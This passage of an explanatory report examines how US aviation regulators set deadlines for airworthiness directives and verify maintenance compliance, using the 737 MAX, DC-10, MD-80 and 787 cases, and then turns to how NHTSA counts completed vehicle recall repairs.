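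The draft shows how easily errors can enter this figure. Its text gives one fire in 20 burn-throughs, but the worksheet on the next page gives one in four, which would raise the risk to 0.15. A note on the worksheet also describes a risk of 0.003 as "very close" to the guideline of 0.02. That description would fit the one-in-four estimate, which gives 0.015, so the drafters probably changed the estimate without updating everything that depended on it. The worksheet also allows 400 days for managing the whole problem, although the handbook's starting formula gives about 4,800. These errors are in a draft teaching example, but a similar error in a real case could determine whether operators receive an order.

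Parts that wear out need a different calculation because their failure rate rises with age. Engineers fit a curve called a Weibull distribution to the failures so far and use it to forecast how many aircraft will develop the defect. In the handbook's standard curve for aluminium fatigue, the failure rate rises eightfold when a part's age doubles. A year's delay therefore adds more risk in an old fleet than in a young one.

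The calculation also includes the chance that nobody finds the defect in time. In the handbook's example of a cracked wing spar, this chance is only one in 20, because leaking fuel reveals the cracks. The chance is close to 100% when a crack grows fast and only a dedicated inspection could find it, but nobody is doing such inspections.

### A deadline in numbers

Suppose each airliner in a fleet of 200 flies 3,000 hours a year, and a valve on each aircraft fails on average once per million flight hours. The fleet flies 600,000 hours a year, so operators can expect 0.6 failures a year. If one failure in ten causes an accident, they can expect 0.06 accidents a year.

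The regulator considers giving operators five years to replace the valve. If nobody replaced it, the expected number of accidents over the five years would be 5 × 0.06 = 0.30, which means a 26 percent chance of at least one. If operators replace the valves at an even pace, the average aircraft flies with the old valve for two and a half years, and the expected number falls to 0.15.

The handbook uses the same shortcut, which is to assume that the average aircraft is fixed halfway through the compliance time unless the engineer has a better estimate of how fast operators will work. This is optimistic if operators wait. If they spread all the fixes evenly over the fifth year, the average delay would be four and a half years and the expected number 0.27. The time before the order takes effect also counts, so a year spent writing the rule and making the valves adds another 0.06.

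The handbook estimates that an uncontrolled crash kills 0.68 of the people aboard, so each accident with 180 aboard would kill about 122. If parts are replaced at an even pace over the five-year plan, the expected number of deaths is about 18, six times the guideline of three. The table shows how the result changes with the one-in-ten estimate, assuming that the rule and the parts are ready on the first day.

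| Chance that a failure causes an accident | Expected accidents per year | Expected accidents over five years, replacements at an even pace | Longest compliance time within the guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.006 | 0.015 | About 8 years |
| 1 in 10 | 0.06 | 0.15 | About 10 months |
| 1 in 2 | 0.30 | 0.75 | About 2 months |

Even if the number of aircraft, their hours and the failure rate were all correct, the deadline could still be wrong by years, because the chance that a failure causes an accident is uncertain. Past failures often do little to narrow the range. Suppose the valve has failed ten times without an accident. That would happen 35 percent of the time if the chance of an accident per failure were one in ten, and 90 percent of the time if it were one in 100. The ten failures make a chance of one in two very unlikely, but they can't show which of the other two rows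 of the table, one in ten or one in 100, is correct. The MD-11 bearing had failed ten times without a crash before the accident at Louisville.

The handbook asks engineers for their best estimate and warns them not to inflate it as a precaution, since exaggerated risks would use up staff needed elsewhere. It recommends rerunning the calculation with high and low values, particularly when a figure depends on how people will behave. The decision is difficult when the high value calls for an order and the low one doesn't. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that the existing handbook and the FAA's related order gave no explicit guidance on using uncertainty in decisions. The new draft tells the board to consider how confident it is in the figures, but its section on risk guidelines doesn't explain how.

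One of the draft's checks could push estimates too low. Engineers are supposed to compare what their model predicts for the past with what happened. For the wing-spar example, the handbook says that if the model predicts more than 0.5 accidents and none has occurred, the analysis is probably too pessimistic. But if the true expectation is 0.5, there is a 61 percent chance of no accidents. An engineer who followed this advice could lower a correct estimate because the fleet had been lucky.

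### The 737 MAX between two crashes

A guess about how people would behave led to deaths on the 737 MAX. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Its flight-control software, called MCAS, relied on a single sensor. That sensor was faulty and indicated that the nose was too high, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November. It gave airlines three days to add instructions to the flight manual on how pilots should recognise and stop the unwanted nose-down movement. The directive required no change to the aircraft. Boeing was still developing the permanent remedy, new software that the FAA expected to make mandatory by April 2019.

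In December 2018 the FAA used TARAM to estimate that the MAX could have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected the software. That was so far above the guideline that the aircraft clearly needed a mandatory remedy. The harder decision was whether it could keep flying until the remedy was ready. Fewer than 400 of the thousands Boeing expected to build were in service, so most of the predicted crashes lay many years ahead, and the expected number over a few months was a small fraction of one.

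Nineteen weeks after the first crash, on 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in similar circumstances, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the model three days later.

A committee of the US House of Representatives released the December estimate a year after the FAA made it. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said the estimate assumed that 99 crews in 100 would follow the directive and respond correctly within ten seconds. The record at the time was much worse, as one of the two known cases of the fault had ended in the Lion Air crash. In the other, on the same aircraft the day before, a different crew had landed safely with a third pilot in the cockpit.

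Under the draft handbook, engineers should assume that a defect will keep causing accidents at the rate already seen, unless circumstances indicate otherwise. The FAA could argue that circumstances had changed because pilots now had the new instructions, but it had no record of how crews performed with them. Replacing one in 100 with one in two would have multiplied the estimated risk by 50, both for the coming months and for the life of the fleet.

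The emergency directive was quick and legally binding but did not prevent the second crash, because it relied on pilots to cope with a defect that remained in the aircraft. The draft handbook recommends calculating the risk that remains after such an interim measure. It also lowers the guideline from three deaths to one when the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic accident on a passenger flight. In the valve example, that would cut the compliance time from about 10 months to about 100 days.

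### The fan blades of the CFM56

The FAA took the ordinary route with the CFM56 engine. On 27 August 2016, metal fatigue caused a fan blade to break off an engine on a Southwest Airlines 737. Debris punctured the fuselage and the cabin lost pressure, but the aircraft landed safely. In 2017 the engine's manufacturer, CFM International, issued service bulletins recommending ultrasonic inspections of certain blades, and that August the FAA proposed making inspections compulsory.

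When airlines commented on the proposal, Southwest asked for 18 months instead of 12, arguing that it would have to inspect many more engines than the FAA had counted. European regulators ordered inspections in March 2018, while the FAA was still working on its final rule. On 17 April another blade broke on another Southwest 737. Debris shattered a window, and one passenger died.

Three days later the FAA issued an emergency directive giving airlines 20 days to inspect blades that had flown at least 30,000 cycles. The agency estimated that this covered 352 engines in the United States. The blade that broke in April had flown more than 32,000 cycles.

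A faster rule might not have saved the passenger. Even if the FAA had issued its final rule at the end of 2017, an airline with a year to comply might not have inspected this blade by April. But the emergency directive showed that airlines could inspect a limited group of blades within weeks. Since fatigue becomes more likely with use, the FAA could have ordered the oldest blades inspected first and allowed more time for the rest. That would have answered part of the airlines' objection about workload, though it would have made the rule more complicated.

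### Disputes over the 2026 directives

The 737 MAX crack directive shows how long it can take to turn advice into an order, even with the manufacturer's support. According to the Associated Press, Boeing sent inspection instructions to operators of the older 737s in 2019, and the FAA made them mandatory in 2021. The FAA proposed the directive for the MAX in November 2025 and completed it in August 2026. Boeing says it had already extended the inspections to the MAX. In both cases, operators could legally ignore the instructions until the rule took effect.

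Airlines objected more strongly to the order to inspect old fuselage repairs on about 427 Boeing 757s. Each aircraft would need up to 263 hours of labour and cost up to $22,355, which is exactly $85 an hour. The estimate therefore seems to cover only labour, and not crack repairs or the income an airline loses while its aircraft is in the hangar. At the maximum, the whole fleet would need about 112,000 hours, a year's work for about 56 mechanics. Le Journal de l'Aviation puts the total cost at nearly $9.55 million.

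Airlines for America, which represents large US carriers, divided the old repairs into three groups. Some had no paperwork, some rested on data that the FAA had never approved, and the rest followed approved procedures. The association thought it unnecessary to follow up every approved repair immediately, and asked for up to 36 months to consult Boeing about those repairs and finish any further work. The association also warned that the volume of repairs and limited maintenance capacity could delay aircraft returning to service, according to Up in the Sky, a Dutch aviation news site. FedEx also asked for more time.

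The FAA refused, saying the directive covered all existing repairs of this type, including those done under approved procedures. If mechanics find a problem, they must deal with it before the aircraft flies again.

The airlines had a reasonable case for treating the groups differently. The TARAM handbook allows separate calculations and deadlines for parts of a fleet that carry different risks. But approval of a repair does not prove that it will last. Le Journal de l'Aviation reports that some of the cracked repairs had no known requirement for later inspections, and that the FAA feared undetected cracks could weaken a main structural element. Settling the dispute would require knowing how often approved repairs crack, which the press accounts do not report.

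In the valve example, extending the deadline by 36 months adds about 0.09 expected accidents if operators spread their work evenly over the longer period, because the average aircraft waits another year and a half. For a defect a hundred times less dangerous, the same extension adds about 0.0009, so an airline that needs the time to avoid grounding aircraft has a much better argument.

### Whether regulators should order more

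The main argument for more orders is that operators skip advice. Air India said so directly, and the FAA's reliance on bulletins after the first failure of the DC-10 cargo door is an older example. An order also continues to apply when an aircraft changes hands or a mechanic fits another part.

However, issuing more orders would not by itself correct a wrong judgement of severity. Boeing told the FAA that the MD-11 bearing was not a safety issue, and that judgement led to a mild letter and kept the bearing out of the directive process. A regulator that ordered work on twice as many potential safety issues might still have missed the bearing. Questioning the manufacturer's estimate of what happens after a part fails would have been more useful.

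One argument for issuing orders sparingly is the work they create. If the FAA turned all of the roughly 2,000 potential safety issues in Boeing's annual reports into directives, it would issue 20 to 40 times as many as it does now. Each would need a worksheet, a legal review and answers to comments, and airlines would have to schedule the work. Mechanics might then give less care to the orders that matter most. That loss of care is plausible, but the cases here do not show whether it happens.

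Maintenance can also cause damage, as in the 1979 DC-10 crash that followed the removal of an engine. Suppose advice persuades the operators of 140 of the 200 aircraft to inspect the valve once a year, and an order would make the operators of the other 60 do the same. Suppose also that an inspection always catches a failing valve, but that one inspection in 200,000 leaves damage that causes an accident. Over ten years, the order would add 600 inspections, which would cause an expected 0.003 accidents. It would prevent an expected 0.18, because those 60 aircraft carry three-tenths of the fleet's risk, so the order is clearly worthwhile. If the valve were a hundred times less dangerous, the order would prevent only 0.0018 accidents and do more harm than good.

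On these numbers, a regulator should readily order work on a serious defect and hesitate over a minor one, especially if the inspection is invasive and has to be repeated. The difficult cases are defects whose seriousness the regulator can only guess. If the inspection is simple and the high estimate is catastrophic, a one-time order protects against a wrong guess with little effort, and the inspection findings would improve the next estimate.

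The regulator also needs to know how many operators have already followed the advice. The TARAM handbook lets engineers count voluntary work only when data shows that operators have done it. If the FAA knew that 140 of the 200 aircraft had new valves, the fleet's expected accidents would fall from 0.06 a year to 0.018, and an order would look less urgent, though passengers on the other 60 aircraft would face the same risk as before.

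## Checking that aircraft maintenance has been done

For most aircraft, the FAA relies on airlines' own records to check that they have done the work it ordered. Those records can be complete but wrong, as happened with a directive on the wiring of the MD-80, a twin-engine airliner. The airlines had all attempted the work, but doubts about how well mechanics had done it led to about 3,450 cancelled flights in the spring of 2008.

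### One directive's path through an airline

In the 1980s, electricity arced from wires in the wheel wells of several MD-80s. The manufacturer issued a series of service bulletins, and in July 2006 the FAA made one of them binding, which gave airlines until 5 March 2008 to inspect the wires of an auxiliary hydraulic pump for chafing or signs of arcing and cover them with protective sleeving. The AD Compliance Review Team's *Airworthiness Directive 2006–15–15 Process Review Technical Report* (2009) gives the history in detail. The FAA's acting head set up the team after the cancellations, with members from the FAA, airlines and Boeing as well as independent consultants.

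To apply this directive, an airline's engineers had to match serial numbers and work out which of four arrangements of parts each aircraft had in its wheel wells, because the instructions differed. Each aircraft's history also mattered, because six earlier bulletins or revisions had described optional changes to the same wiring.

Several airlines had carried out the bulletin on some aircraft before a directive made it compulsory. An airline in this position may sign off the directive after checking only that its paperwork shows the bulletin as done. But mechanics following a voluntary bulletin can use the wider tolerances of the standard wiring manual, and the directive did not allow all of them. At least one airline never compared its earlier work with the directive's exact requirements, so it could have signed off non-compliant work in good faith.

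The engineers write an engineering order for the aircraft that need the work. *Airworthiness Directives Process Review Technical Report* (2009), the AD Compliance Review Team's second report, recommends a table that puts each paragraph of the directive beside the airline's instruction for meeting it. Someone who did not write the order should then check it. Planners turn the order into task cards, the sheets that mechanics work from, and can omit or change a requirement when they do. The mechanic may see only the card, as happened at UPS's contractor, whose instructions covered corrosion but not signs of a failed bearing.

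Stores staff assemble the parts into a kit. Some of the MD-80 kits contained the wrong hardware, and the bulletin also had errors. It specified a size 8 nut for a size 10 screw. It also specified three washers at each attachment of two clamps, while the drawing showed one washer for one clamp and none for the other. A mechanic who finds such an error should stop and ask an engineer, because a mechanic who resolves it alone may do sound work that does not comply with the directive.

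The mechanic signs the card as the work proceeds. US rules also require a qualified person who did not do the work to inspect any job that could endanger the aircraft if done badly. An authorised person then signs a release that returns the aircraft to service. Anyone who knowingly signs for work not done risks losing their licence. The signatures show who was responsible, but not whether the card was correct.

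Federal rules require operators to keep a record of the current status of every applicable directive, including the method of compliance and, if the work recurs, when it is next due. Section 91.417 applies to private owners, among others, and section 121.380 to airlines. The seller must hand the status record over with the aircraft. Operators may discard most records of the work itself after a year, or sooner if the work is repeated or superseded. Two years after the work, an inspector may therefore find an entry recording that the airline complied but no task card to support it. The review team describes keeping all the planning and work documents as good practice, so that the whole job can be reconstructed.

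An airline can ask to meet the directive in another way, called an alternative method of compliance. The request normally goes through the airline's local FAA inspector to the engineering office named in the directive, which must find the alternative acceptably safe. If approval comes after the deadline, the airline remains liable for the flights it made between the deadline and the approval. The FAA had approved a later revision of the MD-80 bulletin as an alternative, and at least two airlines had used it. An inspector who compared their aircraft with the directive's original text could have seen a legal mismatch. The team found that airlines and local FAA offices often did not know which alternatives the FAA had approved for everyone.

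Some directives also require operators to report their inspection results to the manufacturer, even when they find nothing. Without the clean results, the manufacturer might know that operators had found six cracks but not whether they had inspected 20 aircraft or 200.

### What an inspector can see

According to the AD Compliance Review Team, an FAA inspector checking compliance with a directive would typically verify the paperwork and might also look at an aircraft to judge whether the work broadly met the directive's purpose.

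Records are better than the aircraft itself for finding required work that nobody scheduled. An inspector can compare the list of directives with the airline's status list, look for missing due dates, and check that the engineering order covers every requirement. This takes hours, and the aircraft can keep flying in the meantime. The inspector has to go to the aircraft to see whether a mechanic used the right clamp or whether a later repair disturbed it, and often someone has to open panels first.

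Examining the aircraft works best for checking modifications, because the new part remains on the aircraft. An inspection that found nothing usually leaves no trace. The FAA can repeat the inspection and learn that the part is sound today, but that doesn't prove that anyone inspected it last year. The maintenance record may be the only evidence that the inspection was done, so a false entry is especially hard to discover.

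### The DC-10 cargo door

A modification is easier to verify, but someone still has to inspect the aircraft. On 12 June 1972, the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew off over Windsor, Ontario. The door opened outwards, and latches held it shut against the pressure inside. A baggage handler could force the outside handle closed even when the latches had not fully engaged. When the door failed, air rushed out of the hold and the cabin floor above partly collapsed, damaging the control cables that ran through it. The crew managed to land in Detroit.

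The FAA's regional office prepared a directive, but the agency's administrator, John Shaffer, reached what became known as the "gentlemen's agreement" with Jackson McGowen, head of the Douglas division of McDonnell Douglas. The company would correct the door through service bulletins, and the FAA would not issue a directive. One bulletin added a small window so ground staff could see the locking pins. Another called for a support plate to stop anyone from forcing the handle shut.

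The DC-10 that later went to Turkish Airlines was still at the factory that summer. Inspectors stamped its factory records to certify that the modifications were complete. On 3 March 1974 its rear cargo door blew out shortly after take-off from Paris, the floor collapsed onto the control cables, and all 346 people on board died. French investigators found that the aircraft had the window but not the support plate, and that its locking pins were incorrectly adjusted. The FAA made the door changes mandatory after the crash.

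A directive in 1972 would have given the airline a legal duty to make sure that its aircraft had the plate, and would have drawn more attention to the door. Critics of the agreement usually argue that a directive would have prevented the crash, but the airline could have relied on the same stamped records to show that it had complied. An inspector with the bulletin's drawing could have noticed the missing plate by looking at the mechanism, but not by rereading the file.

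### The inspections Southwest missed

Records can reveal a failure like Southwest's. A directive required repeated inspections for fatigue cracks in the fuselages of certain older Boeing 737s. According to the FAA, Southwest operated 46 of these aircraft on 59,791 flights between June 2006 and March 2007 without the required inspections. The airline discovered the lapse and reported it in March 2007, but flew the aircraft another 1,451 times before inspecting them. The FAA said that six of the 46 had cracks.

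The FAA knew about these last flights. A supervisor in its local office accepted Southwest's report under a programme that spares airlines a penalty if they disclose violations and stop them at once, even though the aircraft were still flying. The Department of Transportation's Inspector General told Congress in April 2008 that FAA inspectors had last reviewed Southwest's system for complying with directives in 1999. When Southwest reported the violation, 21 key inspections of the airline had been overdue for at least five years. The FAA proposed a penalty of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009.

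The case embarrassed the FAA as much as the airline. AIN's *DOT Report Says FAA Should Avoid ‘Nasty Shocks’* (2008) describes how an independent panel reviewing the agency's conduct noted accusations of "excessively cozy relationships with industry". On 13 March 2008 the FAA ordered an audit of every major airline's compliance with directives. Inspectors picked ten directives for each aircraft type an airline flew and examined the records and work instructions. For each directive, they read the complete work package for at least one aircraft. They later extended the review to 10 percent of the directives applying to each fleet.

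### American's wiring

The audit soon reached the wiring on American Airlines' MD-80s. A joint team of FAA and airline inspectors questioned how American had secured the wires, and the airline began inspecting the planes again. American said it had cancelled about 200 flights to make sure that the wiring was "installed and secured exactly according to the directive".

On 7 April 2008 FAA inspectors examined nine more of the aircraft at Dallas/Fort Worth airport and found that eight still did not comply. American's own mechanics found that a tenth aircraft did not comply either. The airline began grounding its MD-80s the next day. The FAA later concluded that 286 of them had made 14,278 passenger flights while out of compliance, or about 50 each, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FAA Proposes Its Largest-Ever Civil Penalty Against American Airlines* (2010). The FAA proposed a penalty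 of $24.2 million.

American Airlines maintained that nobody had been in danger. AviTrader, an aviation trade publication, reported the airline's position that the inspections concerned "detailed, technical compliance issues and not safety-of-flight issues". The AviationPros column *To Ground or Not to Ground* argued that the airline had complied with the directive all along.

The AD Compliance Review Team largely supports American on the danger. It sorted the findings at the four airlines whose flights were affected:

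| What inspectors found | Share of findings |
|---|---|
| The airline had not attempted the work in time | None |
| The work was incomplete or unacceptable | A few |
| The work departed from the text, but the FAA later approved it as an alternative, sometimes after corrections | Nearly one third |
| The work had complied, but later maintenance or use had undone part of it | A few |
| The work complied, apart from trivial discrepancies at most | Nearly two thirds |

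The team judged that 70 percent of the findings that went through the approval process would have counted as trivial in calmer times. On that view, roughly nine in ten findings were harmless. Before the Southwest hearings, inspectors had used their judgment about small differences in spacing or clamps. Afterwards, some measured the gaps between wire ties with a ruler to make sure each was exactly one inch. The instructions were also hard to follow to the letter because they gave several dimensions only as approximations.

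The team had reasons to be lenient. Its seven listed members included managers from Delta and Northwest, a Boeing vice president, an official of the airlines' trade association, and the FAA's director of flight standards, whose office had run the audit. The shares the team reported are of findings, not aircraft, and they pool four airlines, so they cannot show how American compared with the rest. The share of aircraft affected can be very different from the share of findings. For example, if each aircraft had five findings, and each finding had an independent one in ten chance of being more than trivial, about 41 percent of the aircraft would have at least one such finding.

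Safety+Health's *FAA hits American Airlines with $24.2 million civil penalty* explains that the FAA's directive was meant to prevent short circuits and arcing, which could cause a loss of power or a fire in the wheel well. Clamps and sleeving keep wires from rubbing against each other or against metal. The review team acknowledged that some installations clearly fell short of general guidelines for aircraft wiring, and it considered the one-inch spacing ordinary good practice. It also described how attitudes to wiring had changed after an electrical fire caused a Swissair jet to crash in 1998.

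American had other maintenance problems at the time. Lincoln Daily News (2009) reported that in August 2008 the FAA sought $7.1 million from the airline, partly for flying two jets 58 times without repairing autopilot faults that inspectors and its own mechanics had found. An FAA team had also made 35 recommendations, some of them in 2006, on how the airline could better comply with inspection procedures. By December 2009 American said it had carried out most of them. These problems make it harder to treat the airline's assurances as sufficient, though they don't show that the wiring was dangerous.

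Most of the deviations were probably departures only from the directive's exact wording, and a few were probably real defects. Settling the matter would take a count of the aircraft on which the wires could have chafed, and nobody has published one. The failure on 7 April is stronger evidence against American's checks. By then the airline knew which directive was in question and that the FAA wanted exact compliance, but aircraft still failed inspection.

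Grounding the aircraft is easier to defend than the size of the penalty. An inspector examining a wheel well cannot calculate whether a misplaced clamp makes a fire more likely, and both review groups agreed that the FAA should not expect inspectors to try. Once an inspector has established that an aircraft does not comply, the law does not allow it to fly. Inspectors therefore have to use their judgment earlier, when deciding whether a small difference from the drawing counts as noncompliance. The AD Compliance Review Team found that some inspectors had stopped asking the engineers who could help with that decision.

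### What the audit found and what changed

FAA inspectors reviewed 5,628 directives across all airlines and reported that airlines had complied with 98 percent, or all but about 113. The 5,628 must include many directives more than once, because the FAA was issuing only about 250 a year and inspectors reviewed a tenth of those that applied to each fleet.

The figure suggests that operators missed little work, but it is weaker evidence that mechanics did the work well, because inspectors had to read the full package for only one aircraft per directive. If mechanics had done a job badly on 5 percent of a fleet, an inspector who picked one aircraft at random would have had a 5 percent chance of picking one of those, and might still not have spotted the problem in the paperwork. If inspectors chose directives at random, a single overlooked directive, like Southwest's, would have had only about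 a one in ten chance of being in the sample.

The AD Compliance Review Team concluded that the system worked well overall but recommended improvements. It said that manufacturers should explain the safety purpose of their instructions and identify the steps critical to it. Airlines should decide before starting work which changes mechanics could easily undo later, and should consider marking those areas on the aircraft. Inspectors should take unclear cases to FAA engineers, so that airlines don't have to ground a fleet because of one person's reading of a drawing.

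The FAA (2009) chartered a committee to continue the work. That committee, the Airworthiness Directive Implementation Aviation Rulemaking Committee (2011), included a vice president of American Airlines and produced its final report two years later. Bulletins written for directives now often label certain steps "required for compliance". An airline needs approval to depart from those steps but can use its own accepted methods for the others.

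This makes it much less likely that a trivial difference will ground an aircraft. It also gives more weight to the manufacturer's opinion about which steps matter. If Boeing had labelled the steps in an MD-11 bulletin according to its 2008 view of the bearing, it might well have left the important step optional.

### The 787 sealant

In November 2026 the FAA ordered work on 60 US-registered Boeing 787s because inspections had been missed during production. Inspectors were supposed to examine the sealant inside the centre wing fuel tank and test how well it stuck. The sealant helps prevent lightning from igniting the fuel vapour.

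Accounts differ on whether anyone skipped those inspections. The FAA wrote in its Federal Register proposal (2026) that certain sealant installations "did not receive" them. AVweb's *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records* describes the problem in the final directive as a lack of Boeing documents confirming them. UA.News' *FAA orders inspections of 60 Boeing 787s over fuel tank risk* (2026) allows that the inspections were either missed or not documented. The proposal does not mention anyone finding defective sealant.

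The distinction matters for judging Boeing's factory, but not much for deciding what to do with the aircraft. Without reliable evidence of the inspections, the FAA could not assume that the sealant was good, and a bad installation could lead to a fuel tank explosion. The sealant is still in place, so operators can look at it and test its adhesion now, which will give better evidence of its present condition than the missing paperwork would have.

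The FAA estimates that this will take 34 hours and cost $2,890 per aircraft, or $173,400 for all 60, not counting repairs. The directive takes effect on 7 December 2026. It also shows the change in how manufacturers write instructions. The proposal makes a Boeing "requirements bulletin" binding and mentions a longer service bulletin only as guidance, so a mechanic can tell which text is law.

The Turkish DC-10's maintenance records were complete even though the work was not, so searching for missing records would not have found it. Boeing's problem was easier to deal with because the FAA could identify the affected aircraft from the gaps in their files.

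### How many aircraft to look at

The FAA ordered inspections of all 60 aircraft, but an auditor checking completed work usually has time to inspect only part of a fleet. A small sample can still expose a widespread failure. If half of American's MD-80s had been out of compliance, the chance that at least eight of nine randomly chosen aircraft would fail was only about 2 percent. The inspectors examined whichever aircraft were at Dallas/Fort Worth, so the sample was not quite random, but the result strongly suggested that most of the fleet had the problem.

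Showing that a fleet is in good order takes a larger sample. Suppose a regulator wants 95 percent confidence that less than 5 percent of a large fleet lacks a remedy. It picks aircraft at random and looks at each one. If exactly 5 percent lack the remedy, each pick has a 0.95 chance of being an aircraft that has it. The chance of picking n such aircraft in a row is 0.95 multiplied by itself n times:

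0.95⁵⁸ = 0.051

0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048

If 5 percent of the fleet lacked the remedy, a regulator checking 59 randomly chosen aircraft would have a less than 5 percent chance of finding it on all of them. The chance would be even smaller if more of the fleet lacked it. So if all 59 aircraft have the remedy, either less than 5 percent of the fleet lacks it or the regulator drew a sample that would occur less than once in 20 tries. To lower the limit from 5 percent to 1 percent, the regulator would have to check 299 aircraft without finding one that lacks the remedy.

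If one of the 59 aircraft lacks the remedy, the regulator can say with the same confidence only that less than about 8 percent of the fleet lacks it. To allow for one such aircraft and still claim less than 5 percent, the regulator should plan from the start to check 93. It should not stop at 59 if the result is good and continue if it is bad, because that gives a poor fleet two chances to pass.

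For small fleets, 59 is more than necessary. The simple calculation treats every pick as if the fleet were unchanged, but an inspector does not put an aircraft back and risk drawing it again. Each good aircraft removed from the pool leaves a larger share of bad ones among the rest, so an unbroken run of good ones becomes less likely. For a fleet of N aircraft of which D lack the remedy, the chance of drawing n good ones is

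(N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − D − n + 1)/(N − n + 1).

Setting D to the smallest number that makes up at least 5 percent of the fleet gives these sample sizes:

| Aircraft in the fleet | Smallest number that is at least 5 percent | Aircraft to inspect, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 19 |
| 60 | 3 | 38 |
| 100 | 5 | 45 |
| 400 | 20 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 57 |
| Very large | 5 percent | 59 |

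Sampling a small fleet saves few inspections, and in a very small fleet the inspector has to look at nearly every aircraft. With the 60 Boeing 787s, the FAA could have asked for inspections of 38 chosen at random. If all 38 had good sealant, it could have been 95 percent confident that no more than two of the 60 had bad sealant. That would have saved 22 inspections, worth $63,580, and possibly left two aircraft with a risk of a fuel tank explosion. Sampling is a reasonable way to audit whether airlines have done a job, but it is a poor substitute for doing the job on every aircraft when the defect can destroy one.

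The calculation also depends on the sample being random. If one repair shop did all the bad work and its aircraft are away on the day of the audit, the auditor could inspect 59 others and learn nothing about that shop. An auditor who knows which shop worked on which aircraft can sample each shop's aircraft separately, but each sample then needs 59 aircraft, or the smaller number in the table.

Checking records takes much less work than inspecting aircraft, but applying the same arithmetic to records only gives an estimate of how many show the work as complete, not how many aircraft have had it done. If an inspector pulls 59 records at random and every one shows the work as complete, the inspector can be 95 percent confident that less than 5 percent of the records show anything else. The stamped record of the Turkish DC-10, though false, would have counted as one of the 59 good ones. If false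 records look exactly like true ones, reading every record in the fleet will not reveal how many are false.

An inspector can sometimes detect a false entry from the paperwork. The stores may never have issued the part, or the mechanic who signed may have been off duty that day. Suppose a careful reader would catch one in five undone jobs from such signs. Then 59 clean records would show only that less than 25 percent of the jobs were undone, because a fifth of 25 percent is the 5 percent that the sample can rule out. To show that less than 5 percent were undone, the inspector would have to find nothing wrong in 299 records, and would still be relying on a guess about how often false entries can be detected. Looking behind the panel on a few dozen of the aircraft recorded as finished would test that guess directly.

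## Counting repaired vehicles after a recall

Unlike an airline, which must record every directive it carries out, a private car owner does not have to accept a recall repair or document it. The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), therefore relies on manufacturers to count the repairs. Manufacturers know which repairs their dealers have done, but they know much less about the vehicles that were never brought in.

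### From defect report to progress report

A recall starts when a manufacturer or NHTSA decides that a vehicle has a safety defect or fails a federal safety standard. The manufacturer has five working days to send NHTSA a defect report, according to *Vehicle Safety* (2024), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO). The defect report identifies the vehicles, describes the danger and sets out the plan for a free remedy.

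The manufacturer must send registered owners a letter by first-class mail within 60 days of the report. It must do this even if it has no remedy yet, and must write again once dealers can do the repair.

The manufacturer then reports its progress to NHTSA quarterly for eight quarters, then annually for three years. It counts the vehicles that dealers have repaired or found to need no repair, those that were exported, stolen or scrapped, and those whose owners it could not reach.

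A small Toyota recall shows what these reports look like. It covers 1,716 vehicles whose driver's airbag might not deploy, and Toyota began notifying owners on 17 March 2025. NHTSA (2026) lists these running totals:

| Quarter | Remedied | Unreachable | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 660 | 0 | 2 |
| April–June 2025 | 1,104 | 134 | 2 |
| July–September 2025 | 1,245 | 135 | 2 |
| October–December 2025 | 1,305 | 135 | 2 |
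| January–March 2026 | 1,359 | 135 | 2 |
| April–June 2026 | 1,389 | 135 | 6 |

Dealers had repaired 64 percent of the vehicles by the end of June 2025, about 15 weeks after the first letters. A year later they were repairing only 30 a quarter. The number of unreachable vehicles hardly changed after the second report, which suggests that it mostly reflects letters returned from the first mailing.

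If the categories do not overlap, 186 vehicles remain. Toyota had apparently reached their owners, who had not acted. However, an unreturned letter may still have gone to the wrong person. One manufacturer found that about 45 percent of owners with open recalls might not be getting its notices, according to NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), a report to Congress on outreach.

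### Which vehicles to leave out

The completion rate depends on what the manufacturer subtracts from the number of recalled vehicles. Suppose a manufacturer recalls 100,000 vehicles. Dealers repair 60,000, another 8,000 have been scrapped or exported, and the manufacturer cannot reach the owners of 5,000.

| Vehicles left out of the total | Calculation | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60,000 ÷ 100,000 | 60% |
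| Scrapped or exported | 60,000 ÷ 92,000 | 65% |
| Scrapped, exported or unreachable | 60,000 ÷ 87,000 | 69% |

The 65 percent figure is the most useful for judging the danger on US roads, because it excludes only vehicles no longer there. The 69 percent figure also excludes 5,000 vehicles that people may still be driving, probably without knowing about the defect. It implies that 27,000 vehicles still need repair, when there could be 32,000.

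NHTSA's standard formula subtracts from the total any vehicles that have been exported, stolen or scrapped, or that are unavailable for "other legitimate reasons". It does not specify whether a wrong address is such a reason. For the Toyota recall, the latest rate is 81 percent with the unreachable vehicles included in the total and 88 percent with them excluded.

The number of scrapped vehicles is also uncertain. A car crushed without paperwork stays in the total as unrepaired, which makes the repair rate too low. Other errors make it too high. NHTSA's outreach report attributes inconsistent data to differences in state rules on scrapping and titles, and one company found that as many as half of the vehicles in transit had been wrongly labelled unreachable.

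A completion rate can rise even when nobody repairs anything. Suppose owners scrap 10,000 of the 32,000 unrepaired vehicles in the example over the next few years. Subtracting these from the number of recalled vehicles raises the rate from 65 to 73 percent. Owners scrap repaired vehicles too, but those still count as repaired. If the same proportion of them is scrapped, 41,250 repaired and 22,000 unrepaired vehicles remain on the road, and the repaired share is still 65 percent. The danger has fallen because fewer unrepaired vehicles remain, so an estimate of their number is more useful than the rate.

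NHTSA acknowledges that it cannot verify manufacturers' counts of repaired, scrapped or exported vehicles, because manufacturers do not have to submit enough detail. An auditor could inspect 59 randomly chosen vehicles, as in the aircraft example, but would first need a list of the vehicles that the manufacturer counts as repaired. The audit would show whether dealers had done the work, but not whether the remedy worked.

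### Completion rates by age and manufacturer

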